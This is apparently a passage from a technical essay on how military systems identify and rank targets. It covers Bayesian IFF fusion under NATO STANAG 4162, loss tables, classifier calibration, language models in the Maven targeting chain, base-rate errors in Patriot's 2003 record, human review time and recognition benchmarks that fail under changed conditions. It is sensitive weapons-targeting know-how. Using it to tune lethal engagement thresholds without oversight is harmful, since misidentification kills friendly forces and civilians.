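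If the interrogator is broken, no friend can answer, so the 0.05 in the formula becomes 1. The number of friends that show both signs rises from 99 to 1,980, and the probability that the contact is hostile falls to about 31%. The profile alone gives the same probability, because silence no longer helps distinguish friends from hostiles.

The operator's display looks the same in both cases. Software with no information about the fault still calculates 90%. If its designers allow for a 10% chance that the interrogator is broken, the result drops to 76%. The best clue to such a fault is several known friends in a row failing to answer, because the interrogator is more likely to be broken than all their transponders.

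Multiplying the 5% by the 2% assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that friendly aircraft that fail to answer are no more likely than other friendly aircraft to show the missile-like profile. An electrical failure could break this assumption by silencing the transponder and forcing the pilot into a steep descent. If 10% of the friendly aircraft that fail to answer show the profile, instead of 2%, the probability that the contact is hostile falls from 90% to 65%.

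Extra sensors can make the mistake worse. Suppose two ships interrogate the same aircraft and neither gets a reply. If the software treats these as independent observations, it multiplies 5% by 5% and calculates a 99.5% probability that the aircraft is hostile. But if friendly aircraft fail to reply only when their transponders are broken, the second missing reply adds no information, and the correct probability is still 90%.

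### NATO's standard process

NATO has a standard for this kind of calculation, STANAG 4162, the Identification Data Combining Process. The third edition dates from 17 April 2023 and was still in force in August 2026, according to a list of NATO standards from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, a 2018 paper by the Airbus engineer Bodenmüller, explains how the process works.

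Each source first produces a *declaration*, such as "reply received" or "no reply". A table gives the probability of that declaration for each kind of object the source can distinguish. For IFF, these might be aircraft with and without a working transponder. The row of probabilities for a given declaration is its *likelihood vector*.

A second table translates this into classes that all sources share, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military. This step uses facts such as how many enemy aircraft would carry a working transponder of that kind. Engineers can prepare several versions of this table for different circumstances, such as when a radar is being jammed.

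The software then multiplies the vectors from all the sources and applies the prior, which the standard calls the *force mix ratio*. It also checks for contradictions, and can alert the operator when one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely, or when the combined evidence points to a class with a low prior probability. The contact in the worked example could trigger such an alert, because strong evidence points to a class that makes up 1% of the traffic.

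The software uses a *loss table* to turn the resulting probabilities into a label. For each possible label, the table lists how bad it would be to assign that label to an object of each class. The software weights these losses by the probabilities and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss.

In an illustrative scoring scheme, labelling a friend as hostile carries a penalty of 100 points, leaving a hostile as unknown carries 50, and other outcomes carry none. A contact with a 90% chance of being hostile has an expected penalty of 10 points if labelled "hostile" and 45 if labelled "unknown", so the software recommends "hostile". At a 31% chance, the expected penalties are 69 and about 16, so it recommends "unknown".

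Commanders can load a different table when the alert state rises or when a contact enters a ship's self-defence zone. If the penalty for missing a hostile rises from 50 points to 300, labelling the 31% contact "unknown" carries a penalty of 94 points, and the recommendation changes to "hostile". The probability needed for a hostile label falls from 67% to 25%, even though the sensor data have not changed. The label therefore depends on both the evidence about the object and a judgement about which error would be worse.

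Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, described a prototype in a German air-defence control centre in 2000, which used both simulated and live data. They judged that imprecise tables did little harm as long as the sensors were well understood. Contradictions between sources remained difficult to handle, though the software could detect them and alert the operator. They also warned that live data behaves differently from what specifications suggest, so engineers can set the tables properly only after intensive testing. The paper is good evidence of how the process works but weak evidence of its performance, because it gives no error rates and Stroscher and Schneider had helped develop the standard.

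The software's results can be no more reliable than its data. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, a radio system for avoiding collisions. Bodenmüller describes software that reads the country of registration from three digits of a ship's identification number, looks up that country's allegiance, and uses the result in its calculation. Anyone can easily falsify these broadcasts, so the software may calculate correctly from a false country of registration.

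Designers of the process knew about the independence problem. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), an earlier edition, had a chapter on combining sources that depend on each other. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes Horizon, a demonstration program for naval staff such as sonar supervisors. Horizon also had a special method for dependent evidence, gave less weight to doubtful sources and explained its conclusions to the user.

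Some engineers prefer Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps ignorance separate from probability. A sensor that can rule out an enemy but cannot tell friend from neutral assigns its weight to "friend or neutral" together. In an example from *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), only 0.16 of the weight supports "friend" specifically, while 0.73 is compatible with it, and the wide gap reflects how much the sensors have not resolved. To choose a label, the software still has to divide the shared weight. An even split gives 40% for friend and 34% for neutral, but these percentages no longer show how much was unresolved.

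### Neural networks and what their scores mean

A neural network learns what a hostile contact looks like from examples, whereas rules and probability tables need a person to describe it. Engineers collect thousands of images, mark the objects in them, and run a training program that adjusts the network's internal settings until its output matches the marks. Given a new image, the network draws boxes around objects and labels each with a type and a score between 0 and 1. It can be trained the same way on radar data, including radar images taken through cloud or at night. The recognition software in the Maven Smart System (MSS) works this way.

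Neural networks learn whatever features separate the training examples, including ones that reflect only how the examples were collected. If most pictures of rocket launchers come from a desert and most pictures of trucks from towns, the background may influence the label. Snow, camouflage, a new camera or an unusual angle can have a similar effect. Networks are also limited by their list of types. One trained on launchers, tanks and trucks may label an unfamiliar farm machine as whichever it most resembles, often with a high score. Designers can add a "none of these" category, but how well it works also depends on the examples they supply.

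A better view of a contact can help software identify it. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) linked recognition to sensor control. They used the computer game StarCraft II to simulate an observing platform and patrolling targets, and compared training with an ideal sensor and with a noisy one. Unlike a classifier that works on single images, a closed loop of this kind can respond to an uncertain identification by taking another look before anyone acts on it.

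When a network gives a label a score of 0.9, the label may be correct more or less than 90% of the time. The last step in a typical network converts raw numbers into positive values that add up to 1, as probabilities do, but this step doesn't ensure that the values match how often the network is right.

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Of 1,000 objects that a network labels "launcher" with a score of about 0.9, roughly 900 should be launchers. If only 700 are, the network is overconfident. Engineers check calibration on images that have known contents and were not used in training, and they can then rescale the scores to match the measured frequencies. The correction holds for conditions like those in the test, but it can fail with a new sensor or in an area where launchers are much rarer than in the test images.

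Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 1% of contacts are hostile, a program that assigns every contact a 1% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between any of them. A commander needs software that separates hostile contacts from friendly ones and also gives calibrated probabilities. The public descriptions of MSS that CSIS compiled include no figures on either ability.

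A statistical method can use a neural network's output as one more declaration. Bodenmüller names automatic target recognition among the sources that Airbus added to the NATO process. To use the network this way, engineers need a table of how often it declares "launcher" when the object is a launcher, a truck or something else. They have to build that table from tests, because an uncalibrated score cannot replace it.

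### Language models

Language models enter the chain later and, in the uses that CSIS describes, work on documents and on records that other software has already produced. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that they can take in thousands of detections from vision software and find patterns over time. For example, a model might find that similar trucks return to one warehouse every night. He also said that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In March 2026 Palantir, which builds MSS, described loading detections from drone sensors into an AI agent, which then recommended possible next steps.

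According to CSIS, a recommendation algorithm ranks the weapons for a chosen target. CSIS does not report that language models rank targets, but a written summary can still influence which targets analysts examine first, because they are likely to start with those mentioned at the top.

The typical failure is a fluent sentence that overstates the evidence. Suppose a pattern depends on five detections, each with a calibrated score of 0.9. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 59%, yet the summary may state without qualification that five launchers have moved into the area. A model can also count one vehicle twice or include a connection that is not in the records. Analysts can catch such errors if every statement links to the original detections and the analysts have time to check them. Claims about intent are harder to check because images do not show what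 an enemy commander is planning.

An anonymous official at the agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Those figures measure speed, and they come from an official whose agency helped run the programme. If the number of proposed targets grows but the number of analysts doesn't, each proposal gets less checking.

### Ranking threats

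Threat evaluation usually ranks tracks using their identity, type, position, course and speed, the range of any weapons, and the value of what the unit is defending.

Much of the calculation is geometry. The software extends each track in a straight line at its present speed to find the *closest point of approach*, where the contact will pass nearest to the ship. For example, two contacts might both be flying at 250 metres a second past a ship that is barely moving.

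| | Contact A | Contact B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 60 km | 30 km |
| Closest approach | 2 km | 25 km |
| Time to closest approach | 240 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Time to reach the ship after an immediate turn towards it | 240 seconds | 120 seconds |

The path to the closest point forms one side of a right-angled triangle. For A, the path is √(60² − 2²), or almost 60 km, which takes 240 seconds. For B, it is √(30² − 25²), or 16.6 km, which takes 66 seconds.

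If the danger is a bomb or a short-range weapon, A should rank first, because on their present courses A will pass almost overhead and B will never come within 25 km. A program that sorted by current distance or by time to closest approach would put B first, since B is nearer now and reaches its closest point sooner. After about two minutes both will be 29 km away, and from then on A will be nearer.

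Other assumptions reverse the ranking. If B turns towards the ship now, it can arrive in 120 seconds, half the time A needs. If both carry missiles with a range of 40 km, B can already fire, but A needs another 80 seconds to come within range. Designers have to decide how much weight to give a contact's present course and how much to give what it could do next. The input also contains errors. At 60 km, an error of two degrees in A's course shifts its closest approach by about 2 km, enough to turn a near miss into a direct overflight or double the passing distance.

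The order in which a crew checks contacts matters because each check takes time. Bertuccelli breaks a Patriot engagement into about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for verification and identification, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. A crew that spends a minute on B has used a quarter of the four minutes before A arrives.

None of these calculations shows intent. A may be an airliner descending towards an airport behind the ship, and B may be a scout guiding someone else's missiles. A wrong label also carries over into the ranking, so an airliner on A's course that was mislabelled as hostile would rank as the most urgent enemy. Its high rank is not further evidence that it is hostile, but an operator under pressure could easily read it that way.

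### How a label loses its uncertainty

Suppose a neural network gives a vehicle a score of 0.72 for "launcher". The display shows every detection above 0.7, so it draws a box around the vehicle. An analyst thinks the label is probably right and confirms it. Because only the enemy is known to have launchers in that area, a rule turns the symbol red, meaning hostile. A second headquarters receives the symbol and adds it to its own map, where it looks the same as a launcher with a score of 0.99. If a drone crew saw that map before reporting a launcher on the same street, the report may look like independent confirmation when the crew only repeated the original guess.

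Air defence has the same problem because, as Bodenmüller points out, Link 16 and the newer Link 22 transmit only the final identification. If a ship on high alert detects the contact with a 31% chance of being hostile, it applies the stricter loss table, labels the contact hostile and transmits that label. Another ship still using its peacetime table would have labelled the same contact unknown, but it receives the hostile label, shown as a red symbol.

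Stroscher and Schneider recommended that units exchange likelihood vectors instead of finished labels. Since the tables define every vector in advance, a unit only has to send a short reference to the right one. Each receiver can then combine the evidence from all units, apply the prior once, and use its own loss table. Every unit must hold compatible tables, and the method does not prevent double counting unless the messages also show which observations share a source.

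Storing the separate observations also makes it possible to correct a mistake. If a crew discovers that its interrogator was broken, the software can disregard the missing reply and lower the probability that the contact is hostile from 90% to 31%. A unit that received only the word "hostile" cannot recalculate and must wait for a correction.

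## Calculation: what small error rates do when enemies are rare

A program that labels 99.99% of contacts correctly can still be wrong in most of the alarms it raises. This happens when friendly aircraft are so common that the tiny fraction mislabeled as enemies outnumbers the real enemies. The share of enemies among all contacts is the *base rate*, and judging an alarm by the program's accuracy while ignoring the base rate is the *base-rate fallacy*.

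### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot air-defence system performed in Iraq in 2003. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). The board put the ratio of friends to enemies at "4,000-to-1". It counted about 60 fire units, each with its own radar and launchers.

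The rates in this calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose ten units track each sortie and each identifies the aircraft once, which makes 410,000 observations of friendly aircraft. Suppose also that the software recognises all nine missiles, and that each missile counts as one real alarm however many units detect it.

| False-hostile rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
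|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

If the software mislabels 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, 41 of its 50 alarms are false. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never labelled anything hostile would miss every missile and still be right 99.998% of the time.

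The actual number of units per sortie may have been higher or lower than ten. The board wrote that possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions, and if all 60 units had tracked every sortie, they would have made 2.46 million observations. A false-hostile rate of 1 in 100,000 would then produce about 25 false alarms, and 27% of all alarms would be real.

How good would the evidence have to be? Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a general formula in a paper on software that predicts violent crime. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the software flags a real case than a harmless one. If π is the base rate and α is the share of alarms that should be real, then

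likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

For a single battery that tracks all 41,000 sorties and all nine missiles once, the last term is 4,556. For half its alarms to be real, the software must therefore be at least 4,556 times as likely to flag a missile as a friendly aircraft. For 90% to be real, it must be at least 41,000 times as likely. In the earlier Bayesian example, the missing IFF reply and the missile-like profile had a combined ratio of 900, which gave a 90% probability when 1% of contacts were hostile. With the 2003 ratio of friends to enemies, they would give about 16%.

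Calibration does not remove the problem. Pollanen proves that rescaling a program's scores while preserving their order does not change the likelihood ratio. A recalibrated program can report the 16% correctly, but raising that figure requires better evidence.

Computer security has the same difficulty. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. The false-alarm rate affects this share much more than the detection rate does, since 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

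Axelsson also expected staff to stop responding to a detector with many false alarms. He cited studies of industrial plants in which operators seemed to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. If that carries over to air defence, false hostile identifications can lead indirectly to missed threats. Better software may not solve this if the volume of data grows faster than the error rate falls. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false-positive percentages had fallen only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of network data had grown by much more. Adding sensors to a military network likewise creates more opportunities for error.

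### Choosing the threshold

A rule for when to fire can weigh each error by its cost, as NATO's loss tables do for labels. Let M be the cost of ignoring a missile and F the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If p is the probability that a contact is a missile, engaging it has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

The base rate enters through p, and its effect is easier to see when the rule is written in terms of the evidence:

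likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (friendly contacts/enemy contacts)

If the two errors are equally bad, a battery in Iraq in 2003 should engage only when the evidence favours a missile by more than 4,556 to 1. In an attack by 200 missiles on a sky with 1,000 friendly aircraft, the threshold is 5 to 1. If missing a missile is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, perhaps because the missile may carry a chemical warhead, the thresholds fall to 456 to 1 and 0.5 to 1. At 0.5 to 1, the battery should fire even when the sensor evidence points slightly towards a friend. Few commanders would accept that, but it follows from the assumed harm of each error and the assumed numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft.

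A second invented example compares two settings of the same software over a month and in a massed attack. The month has the 410,000 friendly observations used above. The attack has 200 missiles and 50 friendly aircraft, each tracked by ten units.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles detected | 90% | 99% |
| False-hostile rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Month with nine missiles: missiles missed | 0.9 | 0.09 |
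| Month with nine missiles: false alarms | 4 | 410 |
| Massed attack: missiles missed | 20 | 2 |
| Massed attack: false alarms | 0.005 | 0.5 |

During the month, the loose setting catches less than one extra missile and produces about 400 more false alarms. During the massed attack, it catches 18 extra missiles and has about an even chance of producing one false alarm, so no single setting is sensible for both.

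The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation in Iraq was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It considered this approach necessary under heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a sky full of coalition aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer saying that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, considered that logic reasonable for Safeguard, because tolerance for risk is very high in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile.

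Commanders can change the threshold without changing the software, for example by setting the weapons control status. The U.S. Air Force lists this status among the tools that air-defence commanders may delegate to lower levels. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, according to Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at confirmed hostile targets, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a formal order. The same aircraft, labelled unknown, may therefore be a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

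Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the Army now lets Patriot crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, whereas they usually engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. This makes sense because crews have less time to respond to missiles, but it relies on the software to tell aircraft from missiles. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile, the aircraft loses the protection of manual mode.

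The right threshold also depends on the action, and a warning to take shelter can use a much lower one than an order to fire. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false warnings of Scud missile attacks in the Kuwait area in the 1991 Gulf War, most of them probably from satellites that had detected other sources of heat, such as exploding bombs. The department counts 46 Scuds that struck the same area. Even if all of them set off warnings, fewer than half the warnings were real. That rate would have been terrible for firing, but it was defensible for warnings because a false one usually meant some time in a chemical suit, while a late one could get people killed. Patriot batteries did launch 22 or 24 missiles at false targets early in that war, when computers controlled the decision to fire, and the units later switched to a manual mode.

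Adjusting the setting as conditions change is harder when friends and attackers arrive together, because defenders then have the strongest reason to use a loose setting just when it most endangers friendly aircraft. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

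### When agreement between sensors means something

The way a network combines reports can also move the threshold. If any unit's alarm can trigger a response, adding units reduces missed missiles but increases false alarms. If two units must agree, false alarms fall, but the network misses a few more missiles. How much false alarms fall depends on whether the units make their mistakes independently.

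Suppose each radar recognises 95% of missiles and mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000. For 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, the expected results are as follows.

| Basis for the alarm | False alarms | Missiles reported | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radar | 41 | 8.6 | 17% |
| Two radars with independent errors | 0.04 | 8.1 | 99.5% |
| Two radars that share the cause of a tenth of their errors | 4.1 | 8.1 | 66% |
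| One radar whose report arrives twice | 41 | 8.6 | 17% |

Using two independent radars greatly reduces false alarms, because both will mislabel the same aircraft only once in a million times. But even a modest overlap in their errors removes most of this gain. If a tenth of each radar's false reports have a cause that affects both, there are 100 times as many false alarms as with independent errors. If the second report is only a relayed copy of the first, it adds no evidence. Given two reports, software that assumes independence will calculate a 99.5% probability that the aircraft is hostile in all three cases.

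A copied track is hard to recognise as a copy when a headquarters relays it under its own name. The War Zone's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense Scare* cites unnamed sources in describing a simpler failure. One radar produced a false "mirror track" of a harmless aircraft and fed it into the network that protects the US capital, where human error made the problem worse. The number of screens showing such a track does not indicate how many sensors have detected the object.

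Errors with a common cause are harder to find because the radars really are separate. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol proposed that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft in the same mode could create a ghost missile. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the hypothesis, a battery may pick up a neighbouring battery's signals, calculate a false target from them and associate it with a real aircraft nearby. If so, putting more batteries close together would produce more false tracks as well as more apparent agreement. Postol called this a guess, but Hawley also attributes a false missile track in 2003 to radar interference. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), matching reports from two batteries and a command centre had made the operators "increasingly confident" before one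 of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

Sensors of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A bomb blast can trigger a false warning from a satellite that detects the heat of a launch, and stray signals can produce a false target on a radar, but the two will rarely coincide in the right place. In January 1991 the first false Patriot targets appeared without any launch warning from the satellites. Since the satellites usually detected launches, the lack of a warning was evidence that the targets were false. A network helps most when it supplies this kind of evidence and counts it against a track.

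### How long a person has to check

Human review is the usual answer to false alarms, but it takes time. The 2026 war with Iran opened with strikes on about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One person reviewing that many targets in a day without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers on duty at all times, which takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts, would have about 29 minutes per target. If two of them had to check every target independently, they would have about 14 minutes.

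Whether 86 seconds is enough depends on what reviewers have to check. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides machine-supported targeting into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. A false positive can arise at any stage. If each stage is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right for only about 86% of targets. A lone reviewer who divided the 86 seconds equally would have about 29 seconds for each stage.

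The average is misleading, however, because forces prepare many targets long before a war starts. Suppose analysts have already examined 800 of the 1,000 and need five minutes on the day to confirm that nothing has changed for each one. This takes 4,000 of the twenty reviewers' combined 28,800 minutes and leaves more than two hours for each of the 200 new targets. But if those new targets are mobile launchers that all appear within the same half hour, each reviewer has ten targets and three minutes for each. A count of strikes per day therefore does not measure how carefully anyone checked the targets.

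False alarms use up review time before anyone selects a target. Suppose software searches images of a million vehicles, 100 of which are rocket launchers. If it finds 95 launchers and mislabels one in every 1,000 other vehicles as a launcher, it flags about 1,095 vehicles, fewer than 9% of them launchers. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 91 staff hours. Staff without that much time must check faster, ignore some of the flags or raise the threshold and miss more launchers.

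### The missing rates

All these results depend on error rates, which have to be measured. The Iraq figures include the number of sorties and missiles, but not how many times a Patriot unit labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile. Even the number of units is uncertain. The Defense Science Board counted up to 62 in one passage and 60 in another, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 54 batteries.

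The rate of friendly shootdowns depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports as 18% of engagements. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000. Neither figure is the false-hostile rate, because crews can reject a false label before anyone fires. Two events are also too few to estimate the underlying average precisely. If such accidents occur independently, two are consistent with an average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in a month like that one.

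False labels that led to no shot were evidently much more common. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television journalist who travelled with a Patriot battalion, reported hundreds of false missile tracks in 2003. There were nine real missiles, so even 200 false tracks would mean that fewer than one missile track in 20 was real. But many of the false tracks matched no aircraft, so dividing them by the number of sorties does not give the rate at which the software mislabelled aircraft. Investigators cannot reconstruct that rate from the battalion's data either, because according to Riggs none of its electronic recorders was working.

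## Bench and field tests of recognition software

In a bench test, engineers run recognition software on images whose contents they already know and count its mistakes. This gives them error rates for the images in the test, but not for other images. Nobody could reconstruct error rates of this kind for Patriot in 2003. Field tests use new recordings of real vehicles, sometimes in snow or partly behind trees. Most of the published work covers ground vehicles, and its main finding is that software can be almost perfect on images like those it trained on and wrong about most others.

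### How testers score recognition

Suppose a test set contains 100 rocket launchers and 900 other vehicles. The software labels 110 of them "launcher", and 90 of those labels are right. Its *detection rate*, also called recall, is 90%, because it found 90 of the 100 launchers. Its *precision*, the share of its launcher labels that are right, is 82%. Its false-alarm rate is 2.2%, because it mislabelled 20 of the 900 other vehicles.

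Precision depends on the base rate, so high precision on a test set full of launchers is a poor predictor of precision on a road where there are hardly any.

A *confusion matrix* lists how often the software gave each label to each type of object. It is more useful than a single accuracy figure, which counts all errors equally, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Mistaking one model of tank for another may make no difference, while mistaking a bus for a launcher could get the passengers killed.

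When software has to both find and label objects in a scene, testers usually report *average precision*. They lower the score threshold step by step and average the precision along the way. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all object types. An mAP of 40% does not mean 40% of the labels are right, and it does not describe the software's performance at any one threshold a headquarters might use.

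A detection counts only if the software's box overlaps sufficiently with one drawn by a person. Testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often set the pass mark at 0.5. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* that this occasionally penalised software for leaving out a tank's gun barrel. Seen from the side, if the hull is seven metres long and the barrel adds three, a box around the hull alone scores about 0.7, which passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.75. The missing barrel would hardly matter to an operator. They write that "reasonable performance" depends on the use.

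### When the conditions change

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described the failure of an experimental program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

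The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which change caused the failure. Later researchers have varied conditions more systematically.

Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, tested a detector at a longer distance than those it was trained on. They adapted a common detector to recognise four of the vehicles in a US Army collection of thermal video, in which vehicles drive in circles in a desert. After training at distances of 1 to 2.5 km, the detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 99.6% at those distances, but only 37.7% at 3 km. At 3 km, it scored highest on the tank, at 62%, and lowest on the pickup truck, at 16%.

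The 99.6% figure overstates the software's performance because the training and test images came from the same one-minute videos. At 30 frames a second, a test image could be nearly identical to a training image. Safdar and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare accuracy with the false-alarm rate, which matters greatly when real targets are rare.

Radar tests cover more kinds of change. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. For decades the standard test was MSTAR, an American set of images of ten military vehicles, on which networks now score about 99%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder set, *ATRNet-STAR*, at China's National University of Defense Technology. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, so guessing would score 2.5%. They trained ten networks and changed one condition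 at a time.

| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy of any network |
|---|---|
| None: the same mix of scenes, angles and radar settings | 96.4% |
| Another radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Another polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| A steeper view from above | 43.1% |
| More cluttered scenes | 33.6% |
| Other sides of the vehicle | 29.0% |

The radar settings mattered much less than the view and the surroundings. The three lowest figures in the table came from three different networks, so a force could not have avoided the problem by choosing the network that did best overall.

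One reason for such losses is that networks rely partly on the background. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every MSTAR image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On the newer Chinese set, accuracy with the vehicle removed was 63%.

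The network's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new scenes only to 30.8%, so the background caused a small part of the loss. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees can block the echoes from a vehicle or add their own, so the vehicle itself looks different in a new place.

Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Software trained at a single angle was 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The last figure is close to Simpson's 25%, although the tasks were different.

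Gaps in the reference images produced the most worrying result. In one experiment, the network trained on images of 30 vehicle types from both a shallow and a steep angle, and of another ten from the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, 45 degrees from the shallow one, it recognised those ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had trained on no steep images of any type. It misidentified about 90% of their images as one of the 30 better-covered types. An analyst who saw good results on those 30 types would have no reason to suspect errors on the other ten.

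A fairly simple precaution is for software to send an image to an analyst when its viewing angle differs greatly from those in the reference set. The software can make this comparison because a force knows the angle from which it took the image. Shaya proposed this but did not test how many errors it would prevent.

### Models trained on general images

Military images are scarce, so models trained on ordinary photographs would be useful if they also worked on military images. Liezenga and colleagues tested this on images from STORE, a European defence project that recorded tanks, other vehicles and people in France and Norway. The images are not public, so none of the models can have been trained on them. The researchers tested whether eight families of detector could find people and vehicles, not whether they could tell one vehicle from another.

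The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, no detector reached 10% on a stricter measure of overlap. Further training on civilian drone images raised one detector's score from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial views but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground views. The aerial recordings all came from France and the ground recordings from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of the view from that of the place. The detectors had not been trained on military images, and a fielded system should do better. The researchers concluded that military images are still essential for training.

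Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, add broader knowledge to the task. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, used a conventional detector to find each vehicle and a vision-language model to name it. They used eight types of vehicle from the same US collection as Safdar and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a list of possible names and told to reason from the vehicle's features, was correct about 74% of the time at 1 km, 73% at 2 km and 36% between 3 and 5 km.

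Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o since its release in 2024, so 36% is not the limit for today's models. Some of the loss is physical, though, because a distant vehicle covers fewer pixels and a better model cannot recover detail the camera never recorded.

The same researchers added simulated rain to a set of 200 artificial desert images. Accuracy fell from 73% to 66% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rose from 69% to 71% for GPT-4o, but the set is too small for a two-point difference to mean much. In one badly degraded image, GPT-4o labelled a tank "boat" and gave a curved hull and the surrounding water as reasons, the kind of explanation that can make a wrong label more convincing.

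van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, studied weather in more detail. CLIP is a type of model that matches images with written descriptions. The researchers covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with simulated snow, rain or solid bars, from no cover to complete cover. Scattered specks did more harm than solid shapes. With about 80% of the image covered, one model lost 60 percentage points of accuracy in rain but only 22 behind bars, probably because the gaps between bars still showed whole parts of the vehicle.

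Special training helped mostly in clear images, where it raised one model's accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0%. In snow, the model's robustness score, which is average accuracy over all levels of cover divided by accuracy on clear images, fell from 54% to 36% after the training. Multiplying this score by the accuracy on clear images shows that average accuracy in snow rose by less than two points, from about 30% to about 32%. The largest model in the study averaged 63% in snow without special training. Better general models may therefore do more for performance in bad weather than extra training on clear photographs. However, the snow in the test consisted of grey dots, and real snow also changes the ground and the light.

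### Camouflage, decoys and altered surfaces

Unlike the weather, an opponent can choose whatever most impairs recognition. Camouflage can hide a vehicle completely or hide only the details that distinguish it from similar ones. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested the second effect in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, using close photographs in which the vehicles were mostly still easy to see. A detector trained on uncamouflaged vehicles was much worse at telling the types apart when they carried branches, netting or covers designed to work against several kinds of sensor.

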